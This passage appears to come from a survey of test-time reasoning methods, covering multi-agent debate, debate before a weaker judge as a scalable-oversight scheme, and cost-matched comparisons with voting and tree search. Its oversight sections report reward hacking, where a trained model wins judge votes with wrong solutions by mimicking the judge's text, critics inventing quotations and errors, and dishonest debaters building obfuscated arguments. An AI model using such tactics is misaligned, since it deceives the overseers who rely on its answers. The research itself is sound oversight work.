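N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five agents are worth about 1.7. On three of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose in early rounds and later declined, as this account predicts.

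### Proposing the right answer and recognising it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, apply to debate the distinction that Iyengar drew for sampling, between producing a right answer and selecting it. They write the gain over an initial vote as

gain = H·R + M·I − V·L

Debate among copies of a model can recover a right answer that was outvoted, find one that no copy had proposed, or replace a right answer chosen by the vote with a wrong one. Suppose the vote solves 70 of 100 questions, a minority of copies has the right answer on 15, and no copy has it on the other 15. If debate recovers 6 of the outvoted answers, solves 1 question that no copy had right, and loses 4 that the vote had solved, it gains 3 questions overall.

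To increase the supply of right answers, the team made many slightly different models by adding small random changes to one model's parameters, then chose four that complemented one another. These are the averages for methods that did not use known answers to choose the agents:

| Matched budget | Vote of 20 | Ordinary debate | Debate with chosen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
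| OLMo-3-7B | 58.2% | 60.1% | 61.5% |

Even ordinary debate beats voting here. With Qwen, however, most of the gain comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored 30%, ordinary debate 50% and the chosen agents 63%. On the other seven sets, the vote averaged 77.5%, ordinary debate 78.3% and the chosen agents 78.1%, so the chosen agents had no advantage over ordinary debate.

A separate experiment tests the theorem's assumption more directly. Zhao and colleagues gave a model either correct or incorrect reasoning of the same length, after removing the answer from both. The correct reasoning moved the model further towards the right answer than the incorrect reasoning did in all four combinations of model and benchmark. These models therefore respond to the content of an argument as well as to the number of agents that support an answer. In the same study, the older and smaller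 Qwen2.5-3B showed no gain from debate, so this ability may depend on the model.

Debate can lose right answers even when it makes the vote more accurate. In one test with Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of the vote rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over five rounds, but the share of questions on which at least one agent was right fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. The two figures were then equal, so a better way of choosing among the agents' final answers could not have raised accuracy further. Zhao's team does not conclude that debate is generally better than voting.

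### Debating only when the model is unsure

If debate helps on some questions and harms others, a program can try to use it selectively. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the leader, answers first. The program stops there if the token probabilities in the final answer suggest high confidence. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If confidence still seems low, another agent offers support, and the program can finally call on an expert. Only one agent advises the leader at a time, so no agent has to read every other agent's answer.

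On average, a question takes the compute for the leader's first answer, plus the compute for consulting others multiplied by the fraction of questions on which the leader is unsure. If consulting takes 1.5 times as much compute as the first answer and happens on 20% of questions, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3 times the compute for one answer. Yoa and colleagues report using about 1.3 times as much compute as a single agent, with better results than voting or ordinary debate across their benchmarks.

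They also prove that selective debate improves accuracy, but their assumptions already contain most of that conclusion. The proof assumes that the other agents often have the right answer when the leader is unsure, that seeing it helps the leader, and that bad advice does no harm on average. The last assumption is doubtful for models like those Huang and colleagues tested, which often abandoned right answers under review. Limiting debate to uncertain answers reduces this risk because fewer of them are right, but a leader that is confidently wrong then never receives advice.

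## Debate before a judge

Debate can also end with a judge's decision instead of a vote (see "Debate among copies of a model"). In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two debaters state their answers to a question and take turns arguing for them. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the transcript and picks the winner. The game is meant to let people supervise AI systems on questions they could not answer themselves.

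Developers would train the debaters on many of these games, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. After training, the first answer can be used without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it leaves experiments to test in each setting.

### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose Alice recommends that the judge go to Alaska on holiday, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks one reply per turn, so the debate follows a single path through a tree of possible replies that is far too large for the judge to read. If both debaters always pick their best reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a weak Go player can watch two professionals play one game and guess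 which is better.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how one path can expose a lie. In this small version, the question is how many of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to give a count for each half of the range, with the two counts adding up to seven, and Bob chooses which half she must split again.

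| Split | Range | Alice's count | True count | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 7 | 4 | 4 | |
| First | 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | Continue here |
| Second | 8 to 11 | 1 | 1 | |
| Second | 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | Check here |

The judge tests 12, 13, 14 and 15, finds that only 13 is prime, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has to check only two sums (4 + 3 and 1 + 2) and test four numbers instead of sixteen. Alice could have put a false count in a different range, but she had to put one somewhere, because if a total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong. If she had answered six and given true counts for each range, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

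The judge saves more work on larger problems. For about a million numbers (2²⁰), twenty splits lead to a single number, so the judge checks twenty sums and tests one number. But Bob has to know at every split which half's claim is false, and for large ranges this takes a lot of computation.

### The complexity result and its assumptions

Let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) equal 1 if the judge decides for Alice after question q and statements x₀, x₁ and so on. Alice can force a win if

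∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

She has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until the judge decides in her favor.

The judge here is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater gives it a solution to check, it can solve problems in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that with two debaters, optimal play and a polynomial number of turns, a suitable judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

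The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computation and assumes that both play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge applies its rule without error, whereas people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy.

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the image, and one always argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from random pixels. Monte Carlo tree search chose each move using 10,000 rollouts.

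| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle debate column is the most comparable to the random-pixel result, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both. In the last column, the judge compared only the two claimed digits, but the honest debater had to win a separate game against each of the nine possible lies. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tests whether honest selection of evidence beats dishonest selection, which is easier than resisting false statements.

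### How it differs from Tree of Thoughts

Both methods explore a tree of text, but they divide the work differently:

| | Tree of Thoughts | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the branch | A program, using the evaluator's scores | The debaters, each for its own side |
| How much of the tree they write out | Several branches | One path |
| Who judges | The model that proposed the steps | A separate party, usually weaker |
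| What the critic gains by finding a fault | Nothing | The win |
| Aim | A better answer | A verdict that a weaker party can trust |

If the evaluator in Tree of Thoughts overrates a bad step, no other part of the system is rewarded for finding the error ("Tree of Thoughts on number puzzles, writing and crosswords"). In a debate, the opponent wins by pointing to that step. AlphaProof's search gives a tactic the value of its hardest goal, much as a good debater attacks the weakest part of an argument. But rewarding critics for winning also encourages them to invent faults that the judge will believe, and later experiments found that critics do this.

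### Reading comprehension with a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the judge weaker by withholding information. The debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge saw only a question, two possible answers and the debate. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text.

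The team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%. Human judges were also good at telling when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%.

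Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. These results are good evidence that lying was harder than refuting lies on this task, because the selection did not use the true answers.

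It is less clear that the arguments helped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that judges in Khan's study did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds did not help. The debaters may have been useful mainly for finding the relevant passages. Khan's team acknowledges that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

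### When the judge can see everything

Kenton's team tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, and the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, hid nothing. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers without any help. These are the results for the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden:

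| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, as strong as the debaters | Worse |

These models are old, but an analysis of the errors helps explain the weak results. The team read 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical mistake. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge failed to use that information.

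Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the team looked at cases where the stronger model argued for its own answer. The judge then accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. After a debate, the judge rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

This can matter for training even if overall accuracy stays the same. The stronger model chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Suppose (the acceptance rates are invented) that a judge accepts 90% of its answers after consultancy, right or wrong, but after debate accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones:

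| Out of 100 answers | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Judge's accuracy | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 75.6 | 14.4 | 77.2% | 16% |
| Debate | 67.2 | 8.0 | 75.2% | 11% |

A model rewarded for accepted answers would learn from fewer of its own mistakes under debate, although the judge is slightly less accurate.

### Critics that know more than the judge

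*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models in a simpler format. A proposer solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

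| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both conditions before relying on debate. An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a mathematics test and likewise finds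 that the judge must be above some minimum level of ability.

The critic's first objection provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The theory, by contrast, describes a long path of replies.

Debate can also mislead a judge when both debaters are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako ran a coding test in which two copies of GPT-5 each defended their own solution. The judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies. The judge apparently concluded that one debater must be right after seeing two confident opponents answer each other's objections.

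### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

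| Judge and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People's accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount after debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups also started at different levels, which makes debate and consultancy harder to compare. When the final question was about a related subtopic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that carries over, but the difference was not significant.

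Combining several people's verdicts, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when similar AI judges discussed their answers, a judge that disagreed with all the others gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one.

### Training with debate

Debate was proposed as a training method, but all of these experiments used debaters that were already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method on competition-style mathematics. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model against a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model wrote a solution as "Alice" and criticised it as "Bob". The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she received, r, and Bob's was 1 − r. In the comparison run, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

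| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The larger benefit came later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to win votes with wrong solutions, for example by adding text made to look like the judge's, and accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable much longer and accuracy held up. This matters on tasks without known answers, where developers could not tell when to stop training.

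The result depended on a length limit for critiques. Without one, Bob learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time. When the team weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and errors, though a rebuttal from Alice partly offset the harm. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which the paper discusses, also found that accuracy rose while critics learned to exploit the judge. Both studies used mathematics, which has objective answers, so they provide little evidence about training on questions of value or taste.

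### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the example with prime numbers, Bob knew which half of Alice's claim was false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when the honest debater does not know where the error is. In debates between people about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

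Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but cannot tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the possible factors into more ranges does not help. If there are 1,000 ranges and only one contains a factor, a random challenge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the lie.

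A judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, since factoring is known to be much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments had no such warning sign. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can raise the same objection to them, claiming that there is an error somewhere without being able to say where.

The complexity result avoids this problem only by giving the debaters unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computation is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what they could have verified with it. That excludes many things a model may know. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge.

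### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the honest critic has to do. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to give reasonable probabilities:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and states how they depend on one another.
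3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

a · (t − p)

where p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In earlier rounds, an outcome drawn from Bob's own next estimates takes the place of t. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

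Suppose the conclusion of Alice's argument depends on ten subclaims all being true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90% and adds that exactly one is false, so he rejects the conclusion without having to say which one. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. She would have to know which subclaim is false to gain on average.

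Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities with somewhat more computation than Alice uses, so a dishonest prover does not win on average. An honest prover can win if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is *stable*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

where a small ρ means a robust argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. The protocol rejects a true claim if every argument that Alice can find for it is too fragile, which is safe but makes it less useful.

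The guarantees also weaken as arguments get longer. With d levels of subclaims, the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ or more. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1/4,096, which may be hard to detect in noisy training. The bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

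An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the figures above follow the corrected version of July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists two remaining limits. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover might still win on particular ones. The guarantees also rely on a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier protocols did.

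## The methods compared at equal cost

Nearly every method covered so far generates more text than a single chain of thought, and more text tends to raise accuracy even without a search. Three rounds of self-refinement take seven model calls, so a fair test compares them with a vote over seven independent chains. Several teams have run such comparisons since 2024. Voting usually matched or beat debate and self-critique. Tree search beat simpler methods in some settings, mainly those with an accurate evaluator.

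### Rules for counting the cost

Hariri and colleagues divide the total into four parts:

total cost = generating + scoring + controlling the search + choosing the answer

Every token counts toward a method's total, including those in discarded branches and trial runs. Two methods that sample the same number of answers can still use different numbers of tokens. For example, a method that compares every pair among 16 answers makes 120 comparisons that voting does not require.

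A token also costs more in a larger model. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate the computation for one problem as

2 · P₁ · T₁ + 2 · P₂ · T₂ + C

where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the evaluator, T₁ and T₂ are the tokens each one processes, and C is the cost of exact checking. Suppose a generator with 7 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens and an evaluator with 70 billion reads them. The generator performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations and the evaluator 1.4 × 10¹⁵. A comparison that counted only the generated text would leave out ten-elevenths of the computation.

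Applying several selection rules to the same stored answers shows which rule chooses best. Measuring what a method saves by stopping early or gains by steering the search requires running each method from start to finish.

### Voting against debate, Reflexion and tree search

Wang and colleagues (2024) allowed each method about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonSenseQA, HotpotQA and the college-level TheoremQA. Self-consistency sampled 20 chains. Debate used six agents over three rounds, for 18 calls, and Reflexion made up to ten attempts with up to nine reflections between them.

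Self-consistency generally beat both methods on four of the datasets and did about as well on HotpotQA. Reflexion did worst. The first six answers in a debate are six independent chains, so any difference from voting comes from the later rounds. Those rounds added less accuracy than further independent chains did, and the answers became less varied from one round to the next. The models date from 2023, and with 100 questions per dataset, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

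Tree of Thoughts was the exception. On the Game of 24 with GPT-4, the other methods stopped improving early, and tree search beat them by a wide margin even after the team accounted for its cost. With GPT-3.5, however, it did considerably worse than self-consistency. The team also changed the generator and evaluator separately, as Yao and colleagues had done, and recorded some of the prices:

| Generator | Evaluator | Solved | Cost of 100 puzzles |
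|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 76% | $159.87 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 72% | $33.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 38% | – |

With the stronger evaluator, the search solved four more puzzles for an extra $126, or about $32 each. More than three-quarters of the original cost went on judging states. By contrast, Wei and colleagues report that across studies of tree search, using 20–30% of the computation for evaluation gave robust gains. Judging still mattered on this puzzle, because accuracy fell steeply when the program chose states at random. The full search also cost more than twice the $0.74 per puzzle that Yao and colleagues had reported, which is another reason to treat the early cost figures with caution.

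### Thirty-six comparisons with error bars

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with confidence intervals, testing three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Mirzaei sampled 16 chains per question and calculated how accurate a vote over any smaller number of them would be. This gives a curve of accuracy against generated tokens, so each method can be compared with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

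For example, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote 1,436 tokens per GSM8K question with Self-Refine, about as many as five chains, and scored 83.3%. Voting at that cost scored 88.1%. The table gives such differences in percentage points, with GSM8K first and MATH-500 second:

| Method compared with an equal-cost vote | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 / −6.3 | −4.7 / −5.1 | −3.6 / −6.3 |
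| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 / −9.0 | −5.3 / −4.2 | −5.5 / −10.1 |
| Best of 8, chosen by the model | −7.7 / −8.1 | −4.9 / −14.1 | −2.6 / −2.4 |
| Multi-agent debate | −5.2 / −5.6 | −2.3 / −2.4 | – |

The other methods were ordinary chain of thought, planning before solving, and Reflexion as originally described. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Voting was reliably better in 10, and the other 26 showed no reliable difference. Only two of those 10 results remain reliable under a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons at once. The experiment could usually detect differences of about five or six points, so it may have missed smaller benefits. But the methods in which the model inspects its own work, shown in the first three rows, scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

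Reflexion needed a version that forces retries because the original retries only when the model labels its answer wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers right, so it never retried, and the method was reduced to a single chain of thought. Reflexion then seemed to perform well for the compute it used, and a reader who saw only the accuracy would have credited this to reflection.

### Counting against judging

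The best-of-8 results allow a cleaner test. Mirzaei took the same eight answers and either let the model choose one or counted the most common answer:

| Model | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Below 7 billion parameters, counting was clearly better on both benchmarks. At 7 billion, the differences could be due to chance.

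A judge can improve on a vote only by choosing a different answer when the vote is wrong. On MATH-500, the smallest model chose a different answer from the vote on 55 of 150 questions, and the largest did so on 24. When exactly one of the judge and the vote was right, the largest model was right 33% of the time on MATH-500 and 20% on GSM8K. It would need more than 50% to beat the vote. The gap between the judge and the vote therefore closed mainly because the model agreed with the vote more often, although these percentages come from very few questions.

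Mirzaei limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method answered, the 7-billion-parameter model's choice beat the equal-cost vote by 2.7 points, contrary to the other results. Those are mostly easier questions, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

The token count also favoured best-of-8 because it left out the tokens the judge reads, and the judge has to read eight full solutions. When Mirzaei included those tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model's deficit on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

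The study did not test tree search or any model above 7 billion parameters, and its judge was a model given a short prompt but not trained to check answers. Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a model trained to check answers beat voting at about 7 billion parameters, so training may matter more than size here.

### When reading leaves less room to reason

Debate has a further cost if an agent must fit everything it reads and writes into a fixed number of tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, calculate the room left for reasoning as

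g = W − q − c − (n − 1) · m

where W is the token limit, q the length of the question, c a small overhead, n the number of agents and m the length of one agent's message. With W = 2,000, q = 150, c = 50 and m = 300, a single agent has 1,800 tokens for reasoning. Each agent in a group of three has 1,200, and each in a group of six has only 300. In a vote among six separate chains, every chain still has 1,800.

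The team tested five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They compared debate and voting in 980 settings, matching the token limit and the number of agents. Voting was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of them. In a statistical test, voting was better in 57% of the settings, debate was better in 0.5%, and there was no clear difference in the rest. The gap was 42 points at a limit of 1,200 tokens, or 13.7 points without the groups that had almost no room to reason. By 6,000 tokens it was below one point.

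Debate can still win if reading other answers raises the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited room. Let p be that accuracy, Δ the amount by which reading raises it, and φ(g) the share of it that an agent reaches with g tokens. Debate can then win only if

Δ · φ(g in debate) > p · (φ(g in a vote) − φ(g in debate))

Suppose an agent's ceiling is p = 0.9, and it reaches 95% of that ceiling with 1,800 tokens and 85% with 1,200. If reading two other answers leaves it 1,200 tokens instead of 1,800, the reading helps only if it raises the ceiling by an amount Δ greater than 0.9 × 0.10 / 0.85, or about 10.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues measured Δ directly for four model-task pairs and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

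This agrees with the martingale result, in which debate leaves the expected belief unchanged ("Debate among copies of a model"), but the cause is different. The collapse depends on reading and reasoning sharing one limit. If messages took no room, the theory would predict no collapse. Models with long context windows rarely face such a tight limit on these tasks, so for them reading mainly increases the compute that debate uses.

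### How accurate an evaluator has to be

Much of this pattern arises because tree search and self-critique depend repeatedly on an evaluator's judgement of quality, while voting needs none. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate that judgement has to be.

CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote database queries in the language SQL for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K. The team compared three methods:

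- Re-ranking sampled five complete programs and returned the one with the highest score, which is best-of-n under another name.
- Iterative correction revised a program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search was a form of MCTS in which each step was one SQL clause or one line of Python.

The team knew the right answers, so they could simulate an evaluator of any accuracy. Their program calculated a solution's true score s, between 0 and 1, then reported s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

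Tree search consistently did worse than the other two methods at τ = 0.8 and below. At τ = 0.9, its accuracy rose sharply and it began to beat them. With a perfect evaluator, it scored 76.2% on Spider, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. Its leads on Bird and GSM8K were not statistically significant. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mostly because it repeatedly completed partial programs to score them.

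Tree search needs a better evaluator because it relies on one at every step. If five choices in a row all had to be right, an evaluator with 80% accuracy would succeed 33% of the time, one with 90% accuracy 59%, and one with 99% accuracy 95%. A search can sometimes recover from a wrong choice, but in practice it rarely explored alternatives once a wrong partial program had a high score.

The team then measured real evaluators by how often they gave the right program in a pair the higher score:

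| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the result of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Running the programs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging SQL to about 90%, but tree search was still not worth the extra time. On Spider it scored 66.0%, against 67.0% for re-ranking. On Bird it scored 22.7%, against 22.3% for re-ranking, but took 263 seconds per question instead of 18. One likely reason is that the simulated errors were random, while a real evaluator tends to make the same error on similar programs. Chen and colleagues left GPT-4 Turbo out of the full comparison because of its price, so it remains unknown whether its 93.8% accuracy on GSM8K would have been enough to make tree search worthwhile.

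GPT-4 was far less reliable at judging its own answers. Wang and colleagues asked it whether each one was correct:

| Dataset | Right answers it approved | Wrong answers it rejected | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% |
| CommonSenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% |

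Approving every answer would have been almost as accurate as the 93.7% for GSM8K, because the other two columns imply that about 93.4% of the answers were right. At these rates, on a problem that GPT-4 solves half the time, choosing at random among the approved answers would succeed only about 54% of the time. Letting GPT-4 reason before judging raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.4% on a separate set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, all written by GPT-3.5.

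The difference from GPT-4 Turbo's 93.8% is probably due to whose work each model was judging. A much stronger model can spot mistakes that CodeLlama-13B makes, but models often lack the knowledge to notice their own. The two tests also used different versions of GPT-4 and different questions. Still, Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired small models with a stronger checker.

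Reflexion's results are direct evidence that poor judgement of its answers limited its performance. When Wang and colleagues gave it correct judgements of which answers were right, it beat voting by a large margin. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, Reflexion did only slightly better than with random judgements.

A trained scorer can be more accurate than a model judging itself, but a long search tends to exploit the scorer's errors ("Step scoring and beam search on competition mathematics"). An exact checker, where one exists, avoids both problems ("Tree search with exact checking: rStar-Math and AlphaProof").

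### Reasoning models

Newer models still produce right answers that they fail to select. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers to each of 186 competition problems from 2025 and 2026. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B then scored every answer without seeing the correct solution, and the program returned the highest-scoring answer.

| Model that wrote the answers | At least one of 80 right | Chosen answer right |
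|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 94.6% | 86.6% |

Qwen's scores separated right answers from wrong ones better when another model had written the answers. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 87.6% of the time for answers written by gpt-oss and 74.4% of the time for Qwen's own. The two answers can come from different problems, so these figures may partly reflect Qwen giving higher scores to answers on easy problems.

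On an earlier set of 120 problems, the most accurate of 20 model configurations scored 75.6% with one answer and 78.3% with a vote over 80 answers. At least one of the 80 was right on 91.7% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average token probability scored 65.8%, so the extra samples reduced accuracy with this evaluator. These results don't compare the methods at equal computation, since the team counted sampled answers and left out the judge's computation.

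Extra agents also add less when a model reasons at length. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (January 2026) tested Pangu-7B, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The tasks were GSM-Hard (harder school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HumanEval (programming).

| Pangu-7B | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
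| One answer | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Plan, then carry it out | 63.4% | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Critique and revise | 67.8% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| Debate among copies | 62.1% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Opposing roles and a judge | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| One answer after long reasoning | 65.9% | 90.0% | 95.7% |

The team reported results for one multi-agent method per task with long reasoning switched on. Planning lowered the GSM-Hard score by 1.4 points, debate raised the ARC-Challenge score by 1.5, and revision lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3.

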